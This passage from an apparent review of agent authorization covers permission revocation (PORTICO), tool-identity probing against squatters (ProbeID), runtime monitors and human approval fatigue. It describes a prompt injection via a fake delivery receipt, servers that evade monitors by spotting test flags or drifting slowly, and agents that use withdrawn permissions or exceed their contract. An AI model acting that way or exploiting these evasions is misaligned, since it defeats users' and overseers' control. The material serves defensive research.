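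In a contract-sensitivity audit, Santos-Grueiro changed the contract for the timeout task in three ways. When he removed the rule for requesting the serialization file, the agent couldn't do the work. When he put the file among the initial permissions, the agent had access to it from the start and no grant took place. When he wrote a rule for the wrong note, PORTICO enforced the mistaken rule and let the agent read that note, which violated the original contract.

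Somebody also has to write these contracts, and nobody measured how long one takes to write or whether two authors would write the same one. Eight templates were enough to produce all the contracts in the test collection, and they recovered 35 of 36 contract structures in a check on tasks that weren't used to design them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, recommends judging such systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. PORTICO does add delay, because each grant takes the agent one additional turn.

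The clearest evidence on wrongful refusals comes from real software. The main test used 14 contracts for pinned versions of well-known Python projects, such as Flask and Requests. In one run, the agent changed Flask's code for user sessions, got permission to read a related file and then could not open the project's packaging settings. PORTICO and the other five systems, including the one with full access, completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden effect. The test shows that grants and closure work in real projects, but it found no difference in safety between the systems.

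In additional runs with several models, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while a system that didn't revoke permissions succeeded in all 42. PORTICO failed because some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask for a new one. It produced no forbidden effects in these runs, so users would have seen unfinished work rather than had a permission left open without their knowledge.

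Three stronger models each attempted three tasks with grants. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three under both PORTICO and the copy that doesn't revoke permissions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one under each. With full access, every model completed all three, but GPT-5.5 went outside the contract in two. Revocation didn't reduce any model's score, but nine runs per system are too few to compare the models.

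### What ten refusals out of ten can establish

Suppose that a system wrongly allows stale use with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent. For ten trials,

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

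The same calculation gives the 26 per cent bound for the ten safe cases in the ToolContractGate test. Six trials without a failure give a bound of 39 per cent, and a bound below 1 per cent requires 299 such trials.

Even an upper limit of 26 per cent on the failure rate is too low for PORTICO's ten refusals, because the runs weren't independent. Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one task as a check that the result is reproducible, not as new samples. The tests after closure used five repeats per task, so the ten runs probably came from two tasks. Two independent trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent.

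This calculation suits a model, which may respond differently each time or to each new task. It is less suitable for the check on a handle, because that check is an ordinary program that gives the same answer every time if the record shows that the grant has closed. Running the same case 299 times would add almost no information, despite the impressive bound it produced. A fault would more likely lie in a case that nobody tried.

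A better test therefore covers the ways a handle can be wrong. It might belong to another file, permit reading but not writing, or come from an earlier phase. The agent might also reach the file without a handle, through a second name for the same location. PORTICO's additional tests include all these cases.

These experiments don't include the race between a call and the closure of a subtask. To test it, a tester needs to vary the order of events. Two calls, each with a check followed by an effect, and one closure can occur in 30 different orders, so a program can try them all. The follow-up study did test closure between an early check and the change. The protected services refused the change unless another valid permission covered it.

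### Agents that lose a permission without notice

PORTICO's tests arranged each stale use in advance, so the follow-up study gives a better idea of what agents do on their own when a permission ends. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a support ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

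The table shows how often the agent completed the change without valid permission when the service didn't check for it. Each model made 36 attempts per column, except Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some requests.

| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could ask about the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
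| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The stronger models almost always stopped when they received a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly asked about the status unprompted. Some of the failures in the first column were unavoidable, because an agent can't know about a withdrawn approval that nobody mentions and no tool reveals. In the other cases, the agent could have seen the withdrawal with its ordinary reading tools. Clear notices evidently help, but a user can't rely on them alone, since Qwen2.5-7B often sent the change before a notice could arrive.

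In another experiment, agents fixed bugs in real software and then tried to publish the result after losing permission to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 published all 12 times when the service didn't check whether they still had permission, and never when it did. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, they published instead to a test site, which they had separate permission to use and had been told to use as a fallback. A contract with such a fallback might also have let agents finish some of the tasks that PORTICO left unfinished.

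*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested stale use with an email task much like the one with the quarterly report. An agent based on Qwen2 7B had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After sending the approved email, the agent received a fake delivery receipt with instructions to send a second email to an outsider. It tried to do so in all 12 attacks. It succeeded in all 9 runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the 3 where that permission had ended with the first email.

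The agent completed its proper task every time. But the three runs under each system followed identical steps, so they amount to a single demonstration. The system that revoked permissions also had advance information about exactly which action each step required, which no real system has.

### Whether permissions shrink in other systems

Several other systems aim to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs, but a small set of permissions can still last too long. Yu and colleagues measure this separately. At step *t* of a task, let *A*ₜ be the permissions that the agent can use, *H*ₜ those that an earlier step needed and *F*ₜ those that the current or a later step needs. The stale exposure over the whole task is

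Σₜ |(*A*ₜ ∖ *F*ₜ) ∩ *H*ₜ|,

the number of permissions at each step that were once useful and no longer are, added up over all steps.

An agent might read a report, draft an email and send it. If it receives all three permissions at the start and keeps them, the permission to read is stale, or no longer needed, at the second and third steps, and the permission to draft is stale at the third, for a total stale exposure of 3. If it receives each permission only when needed but never loses one, the total is still 3, because granting permissions later removes unnecessary access before an action but not after it. In 12 constructed workflows, average stale exposure was 13 under both arrangements and 0 when each permission ended with its step.

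MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of permissions that will suffice for an agent working in a user's online accounts. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it takes into account that some OAuth scopes contain others, and chooses among the remaining options by assigning costs to them. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a set for the whole task. Even the smallest such set can let the agent keep sending mail after it has sent the only email the task required.

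Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), can reduce permissions during a task. A language model writes rules for the user's request, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice", and may propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then checks whether the old rules already allow every call that the new ones would. If they do, the new rules take effect automatically. Otherwise they require approval, so permissions cannot grow without it, even if a hidden instruction has misled the model that writes the rules.

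On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and only 6 per cent of the proposed rule changes needed approval. The software approved these automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent without any updates.

But no event forces Progent to narrow the agent's permissions. In the main example of Shi and colleagues, the agent reads the user's recent emails and posts a summary, and the rules still allow it to read emails after it has finished reading them. Before each update, the model decides whether the last call gives any reason to change the rules, and sending an email is one example of a call that doesn't. Progent would therefore probably still let the agent send mail after it had sent the quarterly report.

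## Testing a tool's identity by its behaviour

A reference monitor can revoke every grant on time and still let a permitted call reach code that nobody approved. Pinning a tool's definition doesn't reveal a change in the code if the definition's text stays the same.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents cases in which an ordinary software release changed what a tool call does. When a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private. The tool's definition also changed between these versions, so pinning the definition would have caught the difference. Two releases of the reference Git server also treated the same call differently, but the relevant part of the definition had not changed.

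The official MCP registry can't supply the missing information. *Same Name, Different Server* compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive server versions there, but could use only their descriptions, package identifiers and addresses.

Somebody therefore has to call the tool and examine its answers. Gupta suggested such tests as a supplement to ToolContractGate but did not evaluate them. Chen and colleagues evaluated them with ProbeID, a system they published in October 2026 together with their eleven-week census of changing tools.

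### How ProbeID compares tools

Suppose the mail server from the quarterly report example also offers `find_contact`, a tool that takes a name and returns that person's details. ProbeID would check it as follows:

1. At admission, ProbeID generates valid test inputs, or probes, from the tool's input schema. They include extreme values, listed options, and calls with and without optional fields. ProbeID sends them to the trusted tool and stores the inputs and answers in a bank.
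2. Before a later use, it secretly draws *m* probes from the bank and sends them to every candidate, meaning every tool that might be the approved one.
3. It puts the answers in canonical form. It removes twelve named fields that normally vary between calls, such as timestamps and request numbers, sorts the remaining fields and rounds long decimals.
4. It measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the stored ones and takes the average.
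5. It selects the candidate with the smallest average. If even that average is above a threshold, or if the two best candidates are too close together, it abstains. With a single candidate, only the threshold applies.

If ProbeID abstains, the host can refuse the call, ask the user or choose a tool by its description, but ProbeID's error bound doesn't cover the last option.

ProbeID measures the distance between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Single values have distance 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. For answers with several fields, ProbeID averages the distances of the fields, counting a missing or extra field as 1. If `find_contact` returns a name, company, telephone number and email address, and new code gets only the email address wrong, the distance is 1/4.

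ProbeID also compares the status code and any change it can observe in stored data. It combines the three distances so that a difference in one of them isn't averaged away:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*output)(1 − *d*status)(1 − *d*state).

Let *μ*ₜ be the expected distance of candidate *t* from the stored answers, over all the probes that ProbeID might draw. The original tool has an expected distance *μ*\*, which is zero if it always gives the same answers. The margin *γ* measures how clearly the wrong candidates stand out. A set of candidates has margin *γ* if

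*μ*ᵥ − *μ*\* ≥ *γ* for every wrong candidate *v*.

If a false `find_contact` gives the wrong email address for 40 per cent of names and is otherwise correct, its expected distance is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. If the original is perfectly repeatable and there is no other squatter, *γ* is also 0.1.

### The number of probes

Let *n* be the number of tools already in the registry and *k* the number of squatters, so that there are at most *n* + *k* candidates. Let *δ* be the permitted probability of a wrong choice. Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is a correct one with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

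*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/*δ*).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that one candidate's average distance over *m* probes differs from its expected value by *ε* or more with probability at most 2exp(−2*mε*²). The probability that this happens to at least one candidate is at most (*n* + *k*) times that bound. If every average is within *γ*/2 of its expected value, no wrong candidate can have a smaller average distance than the original. Setting *ε* to *γ*/2 and the combined bound to *δ* gives the formula.

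For *δ* = 0.05, the smallest sufficient numbers are:

| Candidates | Probes at *γ* = 0.5 | Probes at *γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 1,199 |
| 100 | 67 | 1,659 |

With ten times as many candidates, ProbeID needs only 19 more probes at the larger margin, because the number of probes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But it has to send every probe to every candidate, so the total rises from 480 calls to 6,700. The margin has a much larger effect on the number of probes, which grows with 1/*γ*².

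The formula applies when ProbeID must choose a candidate. If it may abstain, the thresholds that Chen and colleagues derive still keep the probability of a wrong choice at or below *δ*. Guaranteeing that it also returns the original with probability 1 − *δ* takes four times as many probes, or 192 for ten candidates at a margin of 0.5. The 5 per cent limit is a share of all checks, including those that end in abstention. If ProbeID reached a decision in only a tenth of checks, up to half of its decisions could be wrong within that limit.

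The theorem assumes that the original is among the candidates, that the stored answers come from a trustworthy tool, and that the result of one probe doesn't affect the next. ProbeID must also draw the probes at random from the same distribution that defines the margin. An operator can arrange the random draw but can't know *γ* in advance, because it depends on what an attacker changes, so the operator has to decide how small a change the check should detect.

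ProbeID has to draw its probes in secret because a squatter that knows them can answer those correctly and give false answers to everything else. Suppose a squatter doesn't know the probes and answers 90 per cent of inputs correctly. The probability that *m* probes all miss its false answers is 0.9ᵐ, so 29 probes are enough to find one with 95 per cent probability. If the squatter is right on 99 per cent of inputs, this takes 299 probes.

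Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on a live tool that adds two numbers. Against a squatter that was right on 90 per cent of inputs, ProbeID identified the original in 16 per cent of trials with two probes and 84 per cent with sixteen, and abstained in the rest. When the probes were fixed and the squatter's operator knew them, ProbeID always abstained. It never chose a squatter in 14,080 trials, but it couldn't have, because the original was always present and matched the stored answers exactly. If the squatter that was right on 90 per cent of inputs had replaced the original, it would have passed at least 18 per cent of sixteen-probe checks.

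### Choosing among copied descriptions

The main test used StableToolBench, a collection of recorded answers from online services. Chen and colleagues assembled 450 cases, each with an original tool and squatters that had a copy of its description. The squatters changed values in the answers or left out a field. ProbeID had to choose a candidate in each case, using at most twelve probes.

With eight squatters, ProbeID chose the original tool in 95.6 per cent of cases. Three methods that selected by description, including one based on a language model, succeeded in 11.1 per cent, the same rate as guessing among nine tools. All 20 of ProbeID's errors involved squatters that matched the original on every available probe.

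The high score depends on the forced choice. When the researchers applied thresholds based on the theorem to the same 450 cases, ProbeID decided only 69. It got all 69 right, but twelve probes were too few to decide the rest.

The test also doesn't show that ProbeID's distance is better than a simpler comparison. On a larger set of 900 cases, ProbeID tied at 95.2 per cent with exact comparison, which counts an answer as different if anything in it has changed. With four squatters, even a rule based only on the type and length of each answer reached 92.7 per cent, so most of the squatters were easy to recognise.

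The methods did differ when the researchers added noise. They randomly altered about a fifth of the values in every tool's answers, including the original's. With four squatters, exact comparison then fell to 64.1 per cent, while ProbeID's distance reached 92.7 per cent. A third method, adapted from a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), did best at 94.9 per cent. That test checks whether an online service still runs the language model a customer expects. The adapted version compares the whole set of answers with a trusted set instead of matching them one by one. The theorem doesn't cover it, because its score isn't an average over single probes.

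A language model with 32 billion parameters was about as accurate as ProbeID when it judged the same answers. The model took 3.4 seconds per decision on a graphics processor, while ProbeID took 3.5 milliseconds on one processor core. These times exclude running the probes, which usually takes longer than either decision when a tool relies on a slow remote service.

### Refusing a tool that has been replaced

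After a rug pull, the original tool is no longer available, so the host can only accept or refuse the one that now has the trusted name. Chen and colleagues studied this case with 77 tools on four servers. They replaced the servers with versions that gave some wrong answers, and ten of the tools then returned wrong values to an agent. At least one stored probe revealed the change in eight of these ten. The table shows how often those eight passed the check, averaged over 1,000 random draws per tool.

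| Probes | Passed with exact comparison | Passed with ProbeID's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 512 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Exact comparison needed far fewer probes because a false unit conversion typically changes only one of several fields. ProbeID's distance divides that difference by the number of fields, while exact comparison counts the whole answer as different. In the `find_contact` example, exact comparison would raise the margin from 0.1 to 0.4 and reduce the number of probes for ten candidates from 1,199 to 75. The advantage disappears if the answers contain noise that the canonical form doesn't remove.

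Neither method refused an original tool or any of the 67 tools whose answers the replacement had not changed. The researchers later tried stricter thresholds, which halved the number of probes needed to stop all eight replacements, to 32 for one method and 256 for the other. With these thresholds, however, exact comparison refused unchanged tools in up to 3.2 per cent of draws.

They then tested their original rules, without changing them, on 38 read-only tools from eight other servers. Using every stored probe, ProbeID rejected all replacements with a margin above 0.2 and accepted all the originals. But replacements that gave false answers to only one input in twenty passed for 14 of 22 local tools. A replacement for the noisiest weather tool passed even when every answer was false, because the original tool's answers varied so much that the threshold exceeded the largest possible distance.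 The stricter thresholds would have caught these replacements, but the researchers added those thresholds only after seeing the results.

These replacements were real answers altered in fixed ways, not the work of independent attackers. The test was also easy for the unchanged local tools, because ProbeID checked them less than half a minute after admission.

### Wrong values in an agent's work

Chen and colleagues tested whether the check protects an agent, using 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks require several tool calls. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-32B, worked with servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In half of the test conditions, the researchers replaced these servers with false ones that had the same names and descriptions. ProbeID used each tool's whole bank of up to 512 probes.

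After each run, they sent the agent's calls to the original servers with the same arguments. If an original server gave a different answer, the agent had received a wrong value. They excluded images and any values that the original servers didn't return consistently.

| | Calls compared | Wrong values received | Tasks affected | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original servers, no check | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
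| Original servers, ProbeID | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| False servers, no check | 1,476 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| False servers, ProbeID | 1,159 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

Two further runs gave the same numbers of affected tasks. With only 16 tasks, the reduction of 37.5 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from 12.5 to 62.5 points, and the repeated runs don't narrow it because they used the same tasks.

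The benchmark's own scores didn't reveal the wrong values. Task success was 100 per cent in all four conditions. The same language model that the agent used also rated how fully the agent had completed each task, from 0 to 10. Its average ratings were 7.75 and 7.89 with the original servers and 7.89 and 7.97 with the false ones. An agent can therefore convert a force incorrectly and still score well. The comparison with the original servers is a better test of the tool, although a wrong value in an intermediate step doesn't prove that the final answer was wrong.

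In a separate run, exact comparison with 32 probes left 8 tasks affected and used 8,412 probe calls, about one-fifteenth of the 126,428 used by ProbeID's distance with the full bank. The difference of one affected task between the two methods could easily be chance.

### Changes that the probes miss

The 20 wrong values that got past ProbeID in the agent experiment came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used invented names, so the original and the false tool both returned a message that no such matrix existed. The other tool converts several measurements at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes from this tool's complicated input schema, and none used a conversion that the false server had altered.

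Both tools had a measured distance of exactly zero, so they passed every check however many probes ProbeID drew. The theorem doesn't help because the margin is zero. Better probes might help, such as a sequence that stores a matrix and then requests its determinant, but writing one would require knowing how the tool works.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied exact comparison to the last round of the census. The comparison refused only three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the four it accepted had one recorded probe each, which is too few for the threshold to exclude anything.

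Even good probes can't reveal a side effect that leaves the answer unchanged, such as the blind copies that `postmark-mcp` sent. A tool that was already copying messages at admission would also pass, because ProbeID would have stored the compromised tool's answers as its reference.

Tools that remember earlier calls fall outside the theorem because one probe can affect the answer to the next. The researchers tested a counter that adds 1 on every call and a false version that adds 2. When ProbeID used one continuing session, even the original no longer matched its stored answers, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When ProbeID started a fresh copy of the server for each set of probes, it identified the original every time. This result is encouraging for tools that can be reset, but the error bound doesn't apply to it.

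### Test modes and new references

Running a full bank on `send_email` could send 512 real emails at admission and again at each check. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing such tools in a sandbox that returns to the same state each time, or through a test mode that has no real effects. If neither exists, ProbeID should abstain.

One test used a small database whose false version ignored attempts to overwrite existing entries. ProbeID wrote a value, changed it and read it back in a fresh sandbox, and identified the original in all 30 trials. It was equally successful with a tool that accepted any password when it should have rejected invalid ones. It would have missed a back door that opened only for one secret password, because the probes would never have included that password.

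A mail vendor that runs its own server would have to provide the test mode, and a dishonest vendor could behave well only in that mode. The squatters in these experiments did not try to distinguish tests from real use. The user has more control if she can run the server herself and connect it to a dummy mail provider. The dummy would record every outgoing message, so a blind copy could appear as a change in the stored data even if the tool's output stayed the same.

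Testing also takes time. A check with 512 probes took 0.66 seconds on a local server, but a check of a remote weather tool with 96 probes took about four minutes. Recording the banks for the four servers in the agent experiment required 76,174 calls, and exact comparison needed the same number again to measure the tools' normal variation. To save time, ProbeID didn't test a tool before every call. With the original servers, it made 269 checks for about 1,400 calls, so a server that changed between two checks could have given false answers until the next check.

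Legitimate updates cause refusals too. In the test on 38 tools, the researchers reworded error messages, and ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose answers changed as a result. It also refused five of the seven local tools that gained an extra field. It accepted changes in the order of fields or the format of numbers, because the canonical form removes these differences.

After a legitimate update, the operator has to record a new reference. Somebody should examine the new version first, because later tests will accept whatever the server did when the reference was recorded. Renewing approval of a signed definition involves the same decision, but with behavioural testing, even a bug fix that leaves the definition unchanged can make it necessary.

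### Other baselines for behaviour

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) examines servers that return honest answers for the first few calls of a session and then start to return deceptive ones. Its monitor, SHIELD, uses the server's early answers in a session as the baseline for later ones, so it needs no bank and sends no probes. It checks for missing fields, empty results and numbers far outside the earlier range, and it can also use a language model to judge whether an answer is plausible.

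The researchers tested six models on 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and software repositories. They counted an attack as successful if the agent received a manipulated answer and used the false value in its final answer. Attacks succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases without SHIELD and 42.7 per cent with it. SHIELD reduced the rate from 73.8 to 28.9 per cent in finance but only from 70.0 to 64.7 per cent for repositories, where answers are large and vary more.

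SHIELD was least effective against servers that began to withhold data or return empty results. For every model, at least 94 per cent of these attacks still succeeded, because SHIELD can detect that data is missing but can't restore it. It also struggled with false answers that looked normal. If an agent asks for one company's share price and the server returns another company's real price, the answer has the right fields and a believable number. This kind of attack still succeeded 74.0 per cent of the time, down from 90.6. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could change the answers slowly enough to keep each step below SHIELD's threshold.

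The monitor wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of honest answers. The paper describes this rate as low, but if the errors were independent, more than half of sessions with ten honest answers would contain at least one false alarm. The tasks mainly involved reading data, so the results provide little evidence about tools that send mail or change records.

*MCPShield* (2026) uses the tool's own description as its baseline. Before the agent relies on a server, MCPShield sends it mock calls and asks a language model whether the results fit the description. It can therefore test a tool that nobody has used before. But the mock calls carry a flag that identifies them, so a hostile server could read it and behave well until the test is over.

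| Monitor | What it compares the answers with | When the baseline misleads |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeID | Answers recorded at admission | The tool was already compromised at admission |
| SHIELD | Earlier answers in the same session | The server cheats from the first call |
| MCPShield | The tool's description | The description is vague or permits the harmful behaviour |

ProbeID can detect a server that cheats from the first call of a new session, as long as its probes cover the changed behaviour. SHIELD has no honest answers to learn from in that case, but it checks the answers to the agent's real requests, including requests unlike any stored probe. It would have checked the false determinants in the agent experiment, but would probably have accepted them if they fell within the range of the earlier ones.

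## Studies of how people approve and maintain permissions

Most of the protections described so far sometimes leave a decision to a person. ETDI requires the user to approve each new version of a tool, PORTICO requires someone to write a contract for each task, and ProbeID blocks some legitimate updates until an operator examines them. If the user with the quarterly report approves every request, pinning `send_email` protects her only until the next approval request.

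### Permission requests on phones

In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues examined whether this list warned people effectively. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42 per cent didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The 17 per cent in the laboratory was only about four people, but the much larger survey gave the same result, and people rarely understate how careful they are.

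For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded when and under what circumstances apps used protected resources. The phones recorded 27 million data points, or 750,000 per person, far too many for a prompt at each use. In interviews afterwards, at least 80 per cent of the participants said they would have liked to prevent at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. But they could object in an interview without losing a feature they needed, as they might if they blocked a real request.

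Since Android 6 (2015), apps have asked for sensitive permissions while running instead of at installation. Android 11 (2020) added one-time permissions, which end soon after the user leaves the app. It also automatically removes sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for several months. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) found that users were more than twice as likely to deny unexpected requests as expected ones. A well-timed prompt can evidently help people notice something odd.

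A one-time permission would suit an agent that has to send one report, and automatic removal would suit a mail server that the user connected and then forgot. Prompts at the moment of use are harder to transfer from phones to agents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that a phone app uses only a handful of resources, while an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request. Often nobody knows in advance which data it will need, so a list of permissions at installation doesn't work well either.

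### Approval records from Claude Code

The largest collection of figures on agents comes from Anthropic's usage records for its product Claude Code. The records show what many people did in their ordinary work, but they cover only one product, used mainly for programming, and outsiders can't check them.

Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users approve individual prompts by reflex.

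The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. If 97 per cent of the requested commands were harmless, a user who studied every one would also approve 97 per cent. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that many avoid prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

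Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it early.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. This is a reasonable way to supervise changes to code, which a programmer can usually undo. It works less well for emails, which the user can't take back once the agent has sent them.

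A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts. The user chooses once which folders and network addresses the agent can use, and the operating system confines the agent's commands to them. A prompt appears only when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84 per cent in internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

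### Automated approval and planted commands

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip this check. For other actions, including calls to outside tools, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, which could lead it to allow something harmful. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user.

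In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 calls sampled from the company's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for instance because she had approved a similar one earlier. A permission with an explicit scope and expiry would leave less room for this mistake.

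Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to compare the classifier with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's decision. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

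Unlike the approval rates from ordinary use, this result shows poor review, because every planted command deserved a refusal. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the planted command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and may have cared less about damage to a test environment.

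Records from real work show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

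### Independent studies of choices about agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in the software industry supervise a simulated agent through one scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

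One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. A third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Standing rules |
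|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, largely because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that the agent asked about. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

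The difference between standing rules and approving every action was statistically reliable, but the difference between standing rules and screening by a model was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more, because the designs differed in several ways and Yan recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment.

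The people who approved every action refused 60 per cent of the excessive ones, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command. They also lost nothing by refusing. However, nearly everyone in all three groups approved one excessive action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many of them may have welcomed the help, so approving an action outside the task does not always show inattention.

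Wu and colleagues asked 203 people to imagine training a future assistant and to decide whether it could share various pieces of personal data with various tools. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need. Only 3 per cent of participants never shared more than necessary. Participants agreed to share unneeded data about 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

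The researchers then built a system that predicts a user's choices from her earlier decisions and those of similar people. Its predictions were correct 85.1 per cent of the time, or 94.4 per cent when limited to high-confidence cases. Without any record of the user's own decisions, accuracy was 66.9 per cent. Such a system could spare users many prompts, but accuracy means agreement with what the user chose, so even a perfectly accurate system would repeat her mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may decide differently when a real booking depends on the answer.

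A single set of defaults for everyone would probably work worse. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses these data, notes that people differ widely and the same person may share her location with one app but not another.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners about their habits in 18 interviews and then in a survey of 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

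In the survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they took more care with higher-stakes requests (to write, delete or gain higher privileges). But a survey can't show whether they do so under time pressure, which was one of the factors that practitioners said affected their supervision.

Paying attention to permission prompts isn't enough if they don't explain what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains. The reports can't show how often these habits cause harm, because people who had no trouble didn't file one.

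### People who write and renew the rules

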